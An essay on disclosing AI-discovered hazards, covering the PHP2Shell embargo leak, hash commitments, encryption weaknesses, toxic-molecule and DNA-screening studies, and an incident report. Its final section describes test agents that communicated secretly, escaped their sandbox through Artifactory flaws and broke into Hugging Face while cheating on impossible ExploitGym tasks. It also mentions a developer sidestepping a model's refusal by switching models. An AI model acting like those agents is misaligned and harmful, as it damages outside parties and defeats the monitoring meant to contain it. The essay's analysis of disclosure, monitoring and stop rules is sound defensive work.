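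The security company Calif began its audit on 30 July, under an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models. On 11 August it privately reported a way for outsiders to run code on a web server without logging in, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and Wiz, another security company, reported it on 24 August. PHP's developers had seen the first signs of it in 2024, but they knew no way to exploit it and could not agree on a fix.

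The repair was unusually large. Daubois (2026) writes in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that it changed 390 files, and dates the proposed version to 25 September, by which time a 30-day disclosure window would have run out. The developers planned to release the repair on 22 October, but sent it early to large web hosts and some software distributors under an embargo (an agreed period of secrecy).

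The plan failed in the last two days. Most of the times below come from the Foundation, as quoted by Willison and in TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). Poireault's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) reports Amazon's detection, and OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports the attempt on a decoy server.

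| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon detects an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers spread online, with a wrong release time and a wrong severity score |
| 19:30 | PHP announces that it will release the fix a day early |
| About 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake and deletes it, but copies spread |
| 21:57 | One of OffSeq's decoy servers receives a request shaped like an exploit |
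| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software distributor, publishes software that contains the fix |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the fix to everyone |

Daubois blames several people who chose not to wait, including a security company that publicly confirmed the rumour. But the forum user who broke the embargo claims not to have known of any restriction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. That is easy to believe, because somebody who is shown a copy of an advisory may have no way to tell that it is secret. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) recommends keeping the discussion and the patch in one private place on GitHub, but warns that GitHub's advisories have no field for an embargo date. An evaluator should therefore write the restriction and the embargo date into every copy it sends.

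Chainguard had the fix early so that its customers could update the moment the flaws became public. It published the fix more than six hours before the release, which let attackers study it while other users were still waiting. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports don't hold up. Amazon's detection makes Lorenc's worry look more reasonable, whatever he knew at the time. But a recipient who sees signs of attack should report them to the maintainers, who can bring the release forward for everyone.

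Every organisation that receives a fix early can protect its own customers, and is one more that might leak it. If each of 50 recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

With 10 recipients it would be about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest sharing a fix late and only with the organisations that serve the most users.

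The damage was smaller than many people feared. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that hundreds of websites went offline on the day of the release while their owners installed the fix. Whittaker (2026) concludes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the embargo largely held and that the expected wave of mass break-ins didn't come, partly because the flaws were hard to exploit. But there do seem to have been victims. Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network linked to the US government.

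The timing of the leak was also lucky. The secret had lasted ten weeks, and the developers had finished the fix two days before the leak, so they could release it within 23 hours. If the leak had come in mid-September, users would have had no fix to install. An evaluator should therefore agree with the maintainers, as soon as they understand the flaw, on a warning that includes what users can do before a fix exists. Without a warning, people follow rumours, and the most repeated advice on 20 October was to switch off a PHP setting. Daubois says this helped against only one of the two flaws.

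### Rebuilding a flaw from clues

The first leak contained no technical details, but Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cyber research team, wrote in his newsletter that people everywhere immediately began hunting for the flaws and trying to write exploits. Attackers used to need a description or a patch to know where to look. If an AI agent can search a whole program with little effort, they may only need to know that a serious flaw exists.

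The PHP case is only weak evidence that anyone succeeded this way. The request to OffSeq's decoy came seven hours after the leak, but also two hours after Calif's video. The decoys recorded attempts and couldn't be broken into, so they don't show whether the exploit would have worked. The security commentator Adrian Sanabria wrote the following week that none of the public exploits seemed to work. The attempt on 17 October came before the leak, so whoever made it had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

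Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, offers a better example. Willison writes that Madhavapeddy's website began receiving probes for one kind of flaw about ten minutes after a patch for it was posted for public discussion. Automated scanners send probes like these all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. But Madhavapeddy showed that his own agents could find a flaw from a slight hint. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which suggests that one developer's safeguards offer little protection against this kind of search. He concludes that projects must repair flaws and release the fixes faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

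Skilled people could do this before AI, though more slowly. Calif's *php2shell* (2026) recounts that Stefan Esser found a related PHP flaw in 2004 and considered the exploit too dangerous to publish. Two commercial firms eventually built their own exploits.

An evaluator gives attackers a clue whenever it names a target. Echo's search of three projects with an open-weight model cost about $22, or roughly $7 per project. At that price, an attacker who knows only that some popular program has a flaw might spend $3,500 searching 500 programs once each. If a test report names the program, the attacker can spend the same money searching it 500 times.

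Leaving a target out of published results can reveal that it has an unfixed flaw. If an evaluator announces that it will attack six named servers and later publishes results for only five, readers can guess which one is still vulnerable. The evaluator should withhold the list of targets until it can publish all the results.

### Proving a claim with a hash

When a laboratory announces a serious flaw but won't say where it is, it asks people to take its word. Anthropic offers some evidence by publishing a cryptographic hash of each finding, a kind of fingerprint computed from the text. Anyone with the text can quickly compute the hash, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the hash.

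Suppose the full text of a finding were the three letters abc. SHA-3-512, the function that Anthropic uses, turns them into a hash of 128 characters that begins b751850b1a57168a. The laboratory publishes the hash in March and the text in May, once the flaw is fixed. A reader can then run SHA-3-512 on abc with a free program and check that all 128 characters match. If the laboratory had changed the text to abd after March, the reader would get a very different hash.

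This text would be far too short for a real secret. There are only 26³ = 17,576 combinations of three letters, so an attacker could hash them all in under a second and find the match. Anthropic's documents are much harder to guess because each contains a description of the flaw, its location in the code, the steps to reproduce it and several dates. They follow a fixed format because one extra space would change the hash. A laboratory committing to a short sentence such as "we found a flaw in OpenSSH" would have to add a long random string, because attackers could otherwise try the same sentence with the name of every popular program.

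A match between the text and its hash shows that the text existed when the hash was published. Readers need an independent record of that date, such as a copy in a web archive, because the laboratory controls its own website. The match does not show that the flaw is real, that it is severe, or that the model found it without human help. A laboratory could, for example, hash a report that calls a harmless crash critical. Anthropic records up to three severity ratings, from Claude, from an outside security firm and from the maintainer. The maintainer's rating is usually the most convincing because the maintainer gains nothing from exaggerating, but the maintainer may choose not to give one.

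A dishonest laboratory could also publish hashes of a hundred guesses and later reveal only the five that were right. Anthropic makes this easier to notice by never removing a hash and by marking those it withdraws. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only the hash and date, so they can count these withdrawals but can't learn what went wrong. If a claim matters before the flaw is fixed, a laboratory should also let an outside expert see the evidence in confidence and publish an opinion on it.

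### What the public needs to know

Many people have good reasons to want an evaluation's results. A hospital may need to install updates faster if models can now find flaws in well-defended servers, and a government may want safeguards in place before a model is released. These readers need to know how often the model succeeded, what it cost, how much help it had and whether its safeguards were on. They seldom need to know which server it broke into, so an evaluator can usually publish what the model can do before naming the target.

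The conflict is harder if attackers already know about the flaw and users can protect themselves. In October, owners of PHP websites could take them offline, and more than 30 British government services went offline. In such cases, it is often right to name the program before a fix exists, because secrecy mostly keeps the information from users who could defend themselves.

A developer could also use an unfixed flaw as an excuse to withhold an alarming evaluation until its new model is on sale. The developer can nearly always remove the details of the flaw and publish the rest, and it should do so before the release.

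Evaluators have their own interest in publicity, since a dramatic finding attracts customers, grants and job applicants. Calif's page about the PHP flaws has a comic strip and links to coverage in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*. The security blogger shellsharks (2026) mocked the number of people trying to claim some of the credit. Publicity can help users too. Sanabria hoped the hype had gotten technical staff the support they needed to install the fix quickly, and noted that Calif and another company, Trail of Bits, apparently had working exploits and had not released them.

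Material made for publicity can also reveal a secret finding. Calif presumably made its video for the planned announcement, and according to the Foundation, copies of the video helped others develop exploits faster. An evaluator should either wait until the fix is out to make a video or press kit, or guard this material as carefully as the exploit. Someone who isn't responsible for publicity should decide when to publish.

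### What to publish at each stage

| Stage | Safe to publish | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer doesn't know yet | A hash and its date | Any other information about the flaw |
| The maintainer knows, but there is no fix | The model's overall score, its costs and the number of unknown flaws it found | The program, the faulty part, the type of flaw and the transcript |
| The fix is out | The program, the affected versions, the severity and how to update | The exploit and the steps for building it |
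| Most users have updated | The text behind the hash, a technical explanation and an edited transcript | A working exploit, if many devices will never get the fix |
| Attacks have begun, or the secret is out, before there is a fix | Confirmation that the flaw is real, and how users can protect themselves | The exploit, and any detail that users don't need for protection |

Anthropic's public ledger reveals slightly more at the second stage. Once Anthropic has sent a report to the maintainer, the ledger shows the severity ratings and the date of discovery, but it names the project only when the disclosure window closes. These details do little to identify the project because the ledger covers thousands of findings in many projects. If an evaluator had tested only two programs, even the number of flaws would be a strong clue.

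For a larger test, an announcement at the second stage could read:

> In 60 attempts on current server software, the model broke in four times through flaws nobody had reported. The model's safeguards were off, and a typical success cost $210. We have told the maintainers about the flaws and will name the programs when fixes are available.

Attackers can work out a flaw from its patch, so holding back the explanation protects users only briefly, though it may slow down less capable attackers. The three-month wait in CyberGym's main task avoided most of this problem, but three months won't be enough for some software. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs in twelve-year-old home routers, and many of those will probably never receive an update, so there may never be a safe date to publish an exploit that works on them.

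## Hazards that no single owner can fix

PHP's developers could repair PHP, but nobody can patch a weak encryption method because it is a piece of mathematics. The makers of every product that uses it have to switch to a different one. AI models have also exposed hazards in chemistry and biology that have no owner. Whoever finds such a hazard has to decide whom to tell, and the people behind the best-known cases made very different choices.

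### Anthropic's lattice results

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key using a mathematical problem that is easy to set but very hard to solve. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could solve the problems behind most older methods. So organisations are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should resist quantum computers too. The main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

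On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of these lattice problems, which one of its internal models had found. It had shown the work to several independent cryptographers on 16 November. Their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the results, so the public got an expert opinion along with the news.

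The panel concluded that the attack doesn't threaten the standards at present. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the smallest version of either standard, and older attacks need much less computation. The new attack matters because the computation it needs grows slowly as the lattice gets bigger. If breaking a lattice of size *n* took 2 to the power *n* operations, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of operations from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If it took *n* to the power log₂ *n* operations, which is roughly the pattern of the new attack, the same change would raise the number only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. (These figures leave out the huge extra factors that make the real attack impractical.) A bigger lattice of this kind therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain strength in another way, so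 the comparison doesn't apply to them directly, but the panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon.

It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods and to combine methods based on different mathematics. NIST (2026), which sets the American standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

These findings were sought deliberately; the panel describes the work as cryptographic research, not as the by-product of a test. Anthropic could publish nearly everything because nobody can carry out the attack. An earlier result was even easier to handle. In July an Anthropic model helped find a weakness in HAWK, an experimental method for digital signatures, and HAWK was then withdrawn from a US standards competition, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI speeds up Europe’s post-quantum encryption race* (2026). Hardly anyone can have relied on HAWK, so withdrawing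 it fully solved the problem.

The panel also asked AI laboratories to share which systems their models had tried and failed to break, and how much effort went into the attempts. People who must abandon one encryption method need to know which of the others are likely to last, whereas a software maintainer has little use for a list of failed attacks.

### The unpublished weaknesses

Two days after the lattice papers, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that weaken some encryption already in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), told the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. The NSA protects American secrets and also breaks other countries'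 codes.

The announcement didn't identify the discoveries, so it was unclear whether they were the lattice results. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discoveries were separate from the lattice results, new and valid. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre had learned of them from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

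Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected methods and are withholding their techniques and the exact dates of discovery.

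The researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies say they run such tests to learn what a model can do before its release and to find weaknesses early enough for defenders to act. These also count as sought findings, because a test that sets a model to attack encryption is a search for weaknesses, even if its main purpose is to measure the model.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that, in private talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about their rapid progress. British officials heard sometime before 3 December, and the public heard on 2 December. VandeHei adds that the laboratories hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

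Withholding the techniques protects users. It is less clear how withholding the dates protects them, although the dates might reveal something about how fast the models work. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the companies and the government left everyone else unwarned, or judge whether the delay was reasonable. The companies could give the dates in confidence to an independent reviewer.

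### The dispute over the pause

The NSA also asked the laboratories to stop. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, states that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei is less sure that all three paused, and the joint statement doesn't mention a pause. If Anthropic stopped in October, it had presumably finished most of the lattice work by then.

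According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering further measures. People in the AI industry would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the agency would see significant findings first, and AI companies would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

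Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the laboratories' work, and a pause would leave less to steal. It would also limit the number of attacks the laboratories have to keep secret while the rest of the world changes its encryption.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts secrecy about individual findings but opposes slowing research. Goldwasser welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and thinks discoveries that threaten systems in use call for careful disclosure, particularly if defenders need time (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Mathematical discoveries also may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a slowdown would leave adversaries free to make them.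 Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

Her argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. A rival may eventually find the same weakness, but a six-month delay would still help if many organisations changed their encryption in the meantime. The downside of a pause depends on how close the rivals are. One of Reuters' sources estimated that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, and Chinese laboratories are working on the same problems, the pause may already have used up most of the American lead.

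It also matters which work stops. Once a laboratory knows that a method is weak, users need to stop using it. A faster attack would add little to that advice, except perhaps to show how urgent it is, so there is a fair case for not developing one. The case for pausing the search for weaknesses in other methods is weaker, because users need the results to know what they can safely move to. And if the pause extends to tests of new models, a laboratory could release one without knowing how well it breaks codes. Safeguards against requests to break codes would reduce that risk, but the laboratory wouldn't know how much depended on them.

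### Toxic molecules

Chemists faced a similar choice several years earlier. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used an AI model to suggest possible medicines. The model normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute that works on protection against chemical and other weapons, invited the company to a conference to speak about how people might misuse such technology. To find out, the company's staff made the model favour toxicity instead. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that in less than six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and unfamiliar molecules that it predicted would be even more poisonous.

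The team was looking for exactly this. They made none of the molecules and chose not to run software that might have suggested how to make them. They published an account of the experiment without the list of molecules. They wrote that they could easily erase the molecules, but not the knowledge of how to create them again.

No organisation could have fixed this hazard. The closest candidate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty that bans such weapons. It would have gained little from 40,000 untested predictions, because the treaty already forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it appears on an official list. Sharing the predictions would also have created another copy that could be stolen. The useful information was what the model could do. The companies and universities with similar models needed it most, because they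 could control access to those models, but there were too many of them to tell in private.

The public warning may also have given somebody the idea. Derek Lowe, a chemist who writes about drug discovery, doubted that this made much practical difference, since a person who wanted to cause havoc could use an existing nerve agent. His argument makes the publication somewhat less worrying, and it also makes the finding less alarming, as does the large gap between predicting that a molecule is poisonous and having a weapon.

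### Gaps in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. In 2023 a team led by Microsoft began testing whether AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the software would fail to recognise. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) reports that several screening programs missed many of the altered versions. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. It was looking for this weakness, and its test measured both the AI tools and the defences against them.

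No single organisation could fix this hazard, because a handful of organisations wrote the screening software and many DNA suppliers used it. Microsoft's team warned the US government, the software's makers and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of DNA suppliers, following the process security researchers use for software flaws. The software makers worked with the team on improvements and sent them to suppliers before the hazard was made public. The updated programs caught, on average, about 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work. Suppliers who installed the update could still miss some, and other suppliers don't screen orders at all.

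Some of the data that other scientists needed to check the study could also help somebody evade the screening, so the team gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. IBBIS reviews who is asking and why, and gives access in tiers, with the strictest conditions for the most hazardous material. Microsoft provided money to keep the arrangement going, and *Science* agreed to publish on these terms. An evaluator could use a similar arrangement for a dangerous transcript instead of withholding it or making it public.

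### Choosing whom to tell

| Hazard | Who heard early | What stayed private | What reduces the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on lattice problems | Independent cryptographers | Little | A wider choice of encryption standards |
| Weaknesses in encryption now in use | The US government, then at least one ally | The methods affected, the techniques and the dates | Switching to post-quantum methods |
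| Toxic molecules | A conference audience, then the public | The list of molecules | Controls on access to such models |
| Gaps in DNA screening | The US government, software makers and an industry group | The most sensitive data and code | Better screening software |

All of these findings came from deliberate searches, probably because finding a weakness in well-studied mathematics or designing a poison usually takes deliberate effort. But it is now quite possible to find such a hazard by accident. In AISI's Zero Energy test, models used cryptography while trying to break into a simulated company. An evaluator running that sort of test is less likely to employ cryptographers or know whom to contact.

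The best people to tell about a hazard are those who can reduce it. An industry group is a good choice when a few companies control most of the supply, as in DNA synthesis, but no comparable group could change the encryption in the world's phones, banks and power stations. A standards body can recommend a different method, and most suppliers will eventually follow, but this takes years and mostly happens in public. A government can order its own departments to switch and press companies to do the same, but it may also be tempted to exploit the weakness.

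Different recipients need different amounts of detail. A standards body needs to know which method is weak and how strong the attack is, and a few experts need the attack itself to check it. A bank needs to know only what to replace and by when. Sometimes, as with the list of molecules, nobody needs the dangerous part, and an evaluator can meet its duty to warn without sharing it.

### When the repair takes years

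A disclosure window of 30 or 90 days makes no sense for an encryption method, because replacing one takes much longer. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to have switched to a new method by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

Even a finished switch to stronger encryption doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Spies can store encrypted messages today and read them once they know how, and the NSA believes that adversaries are already collecting them. Suppose a hospital sends a record in 2027 that should stay secret for 25 years. If the hospital uses a weak method and somebody records the message, it will stay secret only if no attack becomes practical before 2052. Changing the method in 2030 would protect only later records. Every month without a warning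 therefore adds messages that nobody can protect afterwards. A delay does less harm to data that loses its value quickly, such as a password that the user will change next week.

Unlike PHP's users, defenders here already have a replacement, and the companies say the new weaknesses don't affect it. The US government could therefore tell people what to do without saying exactly what was wrong. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

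But vague warnings also do harm. An organisation with ten old systems and enough money to replace two this year needs to know which are most exposed. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that people without solid information are panicking, and that panic is an expensive way to carry out major upgrades. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost a lot of its value after the announcement. The companies that found the weaknesses can also prioritise their own most exposed systems, while their competitors and customers can't prioritise theirs.

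Naming the weak method would help defenders set priorities, but it would also tell attackers where to look. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, so the main danger is from other states, which have probably begun searching already. They also have far fewer widely used encryption methods to search than popular programs, so keeping the method's name secret protects less than withholding the name of a vulnerable PHP function did. Early naming therefore looks reasonable if an attack still needs enormous computing power. It looks much riskier if the name would let a skilled team rebuild an attack that needs little computing power within weeks, and outsiders can't tell which is true.

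An evaluator in this position could replace the single deadline with a series of dates. It could announce at once that a weakness exists and what people should use instead. Every six months, independent cryptographers who had seen the evidence could decide whether to name the weak method, and later whether to publish the attack. They would have to give reasons for any further delay. Without these reviews, an evaluator that waited for the repair to be complete might never publish, because some old machines will never change their encryption.

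### Governments first, and everyone else

An American laboratory has good reasons to tell its own government first. It can't contact every company that uses an encryption method without news of the weakness getting out. VandeHei regards the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis, and the NSA's warning reached more people than a company's probably would have. Telling thirty governments at once would also inform thirty intelligence services, some of which would use the weakness before anyone had replaced the method.

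People in Germany and Brazil rely on the same mathematics as people in Ohio, and the duty of rescue extends to them too. The British government got a private explanation. European Union members, however, worried that Washington was not giving them full information, according to Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Politico's reporting. Clark and Roussi (2026), in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus*, describe European officials' fear that they will have to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge the security of their own infrastructure.

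They have some reason to be wary. In 2013, NIST advised people to stop using a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents revived suspicions that it had a back door. In its December announcement, the NSA warned people rather than keeping a weakness secret. But an agency that breaks codes benefits for as long as foreign targets keep using weak ones. The United States has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it knows about, but Soghoian doubts that it weighs secrecy and safety fairly. He wants NIST to speak for the government on encryption, and cryptographers to receive briefings that they are free to discuss.

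Security clearances would make the problem worse. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Foreign governments would also find it harder to get an independent opinion, because most experts who had seen the evidence would be Americans legally barred from discussing it.

A laboratory can reduce this conflict by disclosing its conclusion separately from its attack. Other countries need to know which methods to abandon and how soon, and the laboratory could tell their standards bodies and cyber defence agencies on the same day as the NSA. It could give the attack only to a small panel of cryptographers from several countries. Anthropic did something similar when it gave independent experts two weeks to examine its lattice results, but that case was much easier because a leak would have hurt nobody. A practical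 attack would require a smaller panel and much tighter security, and a government might still object.

Evaluators outside the United States face the same problem but would turn to different agencies. A Dutch university group that found a weakness could ask its national response team for help and consult one or two cryptographers it trusted. A Chinese group would have fewer choices because China restricts sending such details abroad.

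If the American government classifies a finding, a laboratory can't lawfully share it with a foreign panel. But in early December 2026, the pause was reportedly a request, and the stricter rules were still proposals. A laboratory that keeps quiet at an agency's request does so by choice, so it shares responsibility for any harm the delay causes people in other countries.

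## When the test itself harms outsiders

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on the test. Nobody at OpenAI intended this, but because its test caused the harm, OpenAI had stricter duties than an evaluator that only finds a flaw. It had to stop the test, warn everyone affected and repair the damage.

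The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a flaw in a program into a working exploit. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the limits of its models' abilities. The set included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some might be impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to communicate, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the unsolved 198.

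A persistent agent with an impossible task has an incentive to look for help outside the test. Evaluators can reduce this incentive by letting agents report that a task can't be done and crediting correct reports. Some agents may then give up too early, making the model look less capable than it is. Evaluators could check for this by including some hard tasks they know the model can solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes similar changes to how the company trains its models, so that they stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

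### From the first alert to the public statement

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of Artifactory, the service that supplies software to the test environment |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in Artifactory to its vendor, JFrog |
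| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, and go on to use a different flaw in Artifactory |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link to its own test and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

An internal team at OpenAI had seen an even earlier sign of trouble in late May, when an agent communicated with other agents and reached the internet, which it should not have been able to access. The leaders who dealt with the compromise in July did not realise that the agents' communication mattered.

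OpenAI then took a week to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because the intruder had taken them.

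### Why reporting the first flaw wasn't enough

OpenAI reported promptly to JFrog on 6 July, which met a duty to the other organisations that run Artifactory. But the report did not protect Hugging Face, which was in danger from the agents whether or not it used Artifactory. Only OpenAI could protect Hugging Face at that point, by keeping the agents contained or leaving them switched off.

Besides sending a report, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, removed a shared login, blocked the vulnerable routes and rebuilt the service before resuming the tests. These repairs closed the way out that the agents had already used. But OpenAI had also learned that its agents would search for an unknown flaw and exploit it, and the repairs didn't make them less likely to do so again, so the repairs alone didn't make it safe to leave the agents unsupervised.

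OpenAI also resumed testing on a large scale, launching tens of thousands of agents in the new ExploitGym experiments, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It would have been safer to start with a few agents, with somebody watching them and no route to the internet even if Artifactory failed again. Before restarting, staff could have read the earlier transcripts to learn what the agents were trying to do, and asked other teams whether they had seen anything similar. That might have brought the observation from May to the people who needed it.

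The decision on 27 June is easier to defend because many security alerts prove harmless, and OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. By 5 July the company knew that agents had taken control of part of its test environment, so it had much less reason to assume the test was harmless. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. Its blog post, published the same day, uses "should have", which is fairer to the people the test harmed.

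### When to stop a test

An evaluator should stop a test long before it is sure that something has gone wrong. Suppose that a day's pause would cost the evaluator $20,000 and an escape would cost other people $10 million. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of an escape is higher than

$20,000 / $10,000,000 = 0.2%

These figures are invented, but they show why it makes sense to pause for alerts that will nearly always turn out to be false. They also show why staff may not do so, since the evaluator bears the burden of pausing but an escape would harm strangers.

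OpenAI has since changed its default. It now aims to have its monitoring system notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

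An hour would have been fast enough to limit the damage in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to go from their first foothold in Hugging Face's systems to controlling several parts of them. Limiting the damage from a faster attack would require the automatic version. The rule also depends on someone classifying the alert as serious. The staff who answered the June alert knew the activity was real but didn't think it required them to stop the test.

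The monitoring reads the reasoning that a model writes as it works. OpenAI had such monitors before the incident but didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate probably overstates how well the system would catch future incidents, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this one.

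OpenAI also found that its models became over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Evaluators may therefore be able to turn off refusals, so that refusals don't distort the score, while keeping instructions to stay within the test. They would need to check that these instructions don't also stop the model from attacking its proper target.

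Stopping a test can take longer than people expect. OpenAI began halting ExploitGym runs on 19 July and fully blocked new ones the next day. Staff reported on 23 July that all work with the main model's family had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. Before a test begins, an evaluator should know where every copy of the model is running. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

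### Who should have heard, and when

| Who | What OpenAI owed them | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | An immediate warning, evidence of what the agents had done, and help | A message on 20 July, followed by a joint investigation and access to restricted models |
| JFrog | A report of each flaw the agents had used | One report on 6 July, and others later that month |
| People whose exposed logins the agents had used | A warning to change them, and an account of what the agents had done with them | General advice from Hugging Face to its own users on 16 July |
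| Other online services | A warning, and an accurate account of what the agents had reached | Direct notices from OpenAI, which had not finished sending them on 28 July |
| The public | A prompt admission of responsibility and a full explanation | OpenAI's statement on 21 July and its technical report on 26 August |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the intrusion the same day it connected it to its own agents, and told the public the next day. Most of the delay came from OpenAI not noticing what its agents were doing. In the meantime, Hugging Face had to treat the intruder as a possible criminal. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company brought in outside investigators, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

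JFrog fixed the flaws and has praised OpenAI's cooperation. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) explains that the company could protect its cloud customers itself, but organisations that ran their own copies had to install the update. OpenAI's agents had been using the second flaw for well over a week before OpenAI's staff knew about it. During that time, a working exploit was in use on the internet and JFrog had no chance to repair the flaw.

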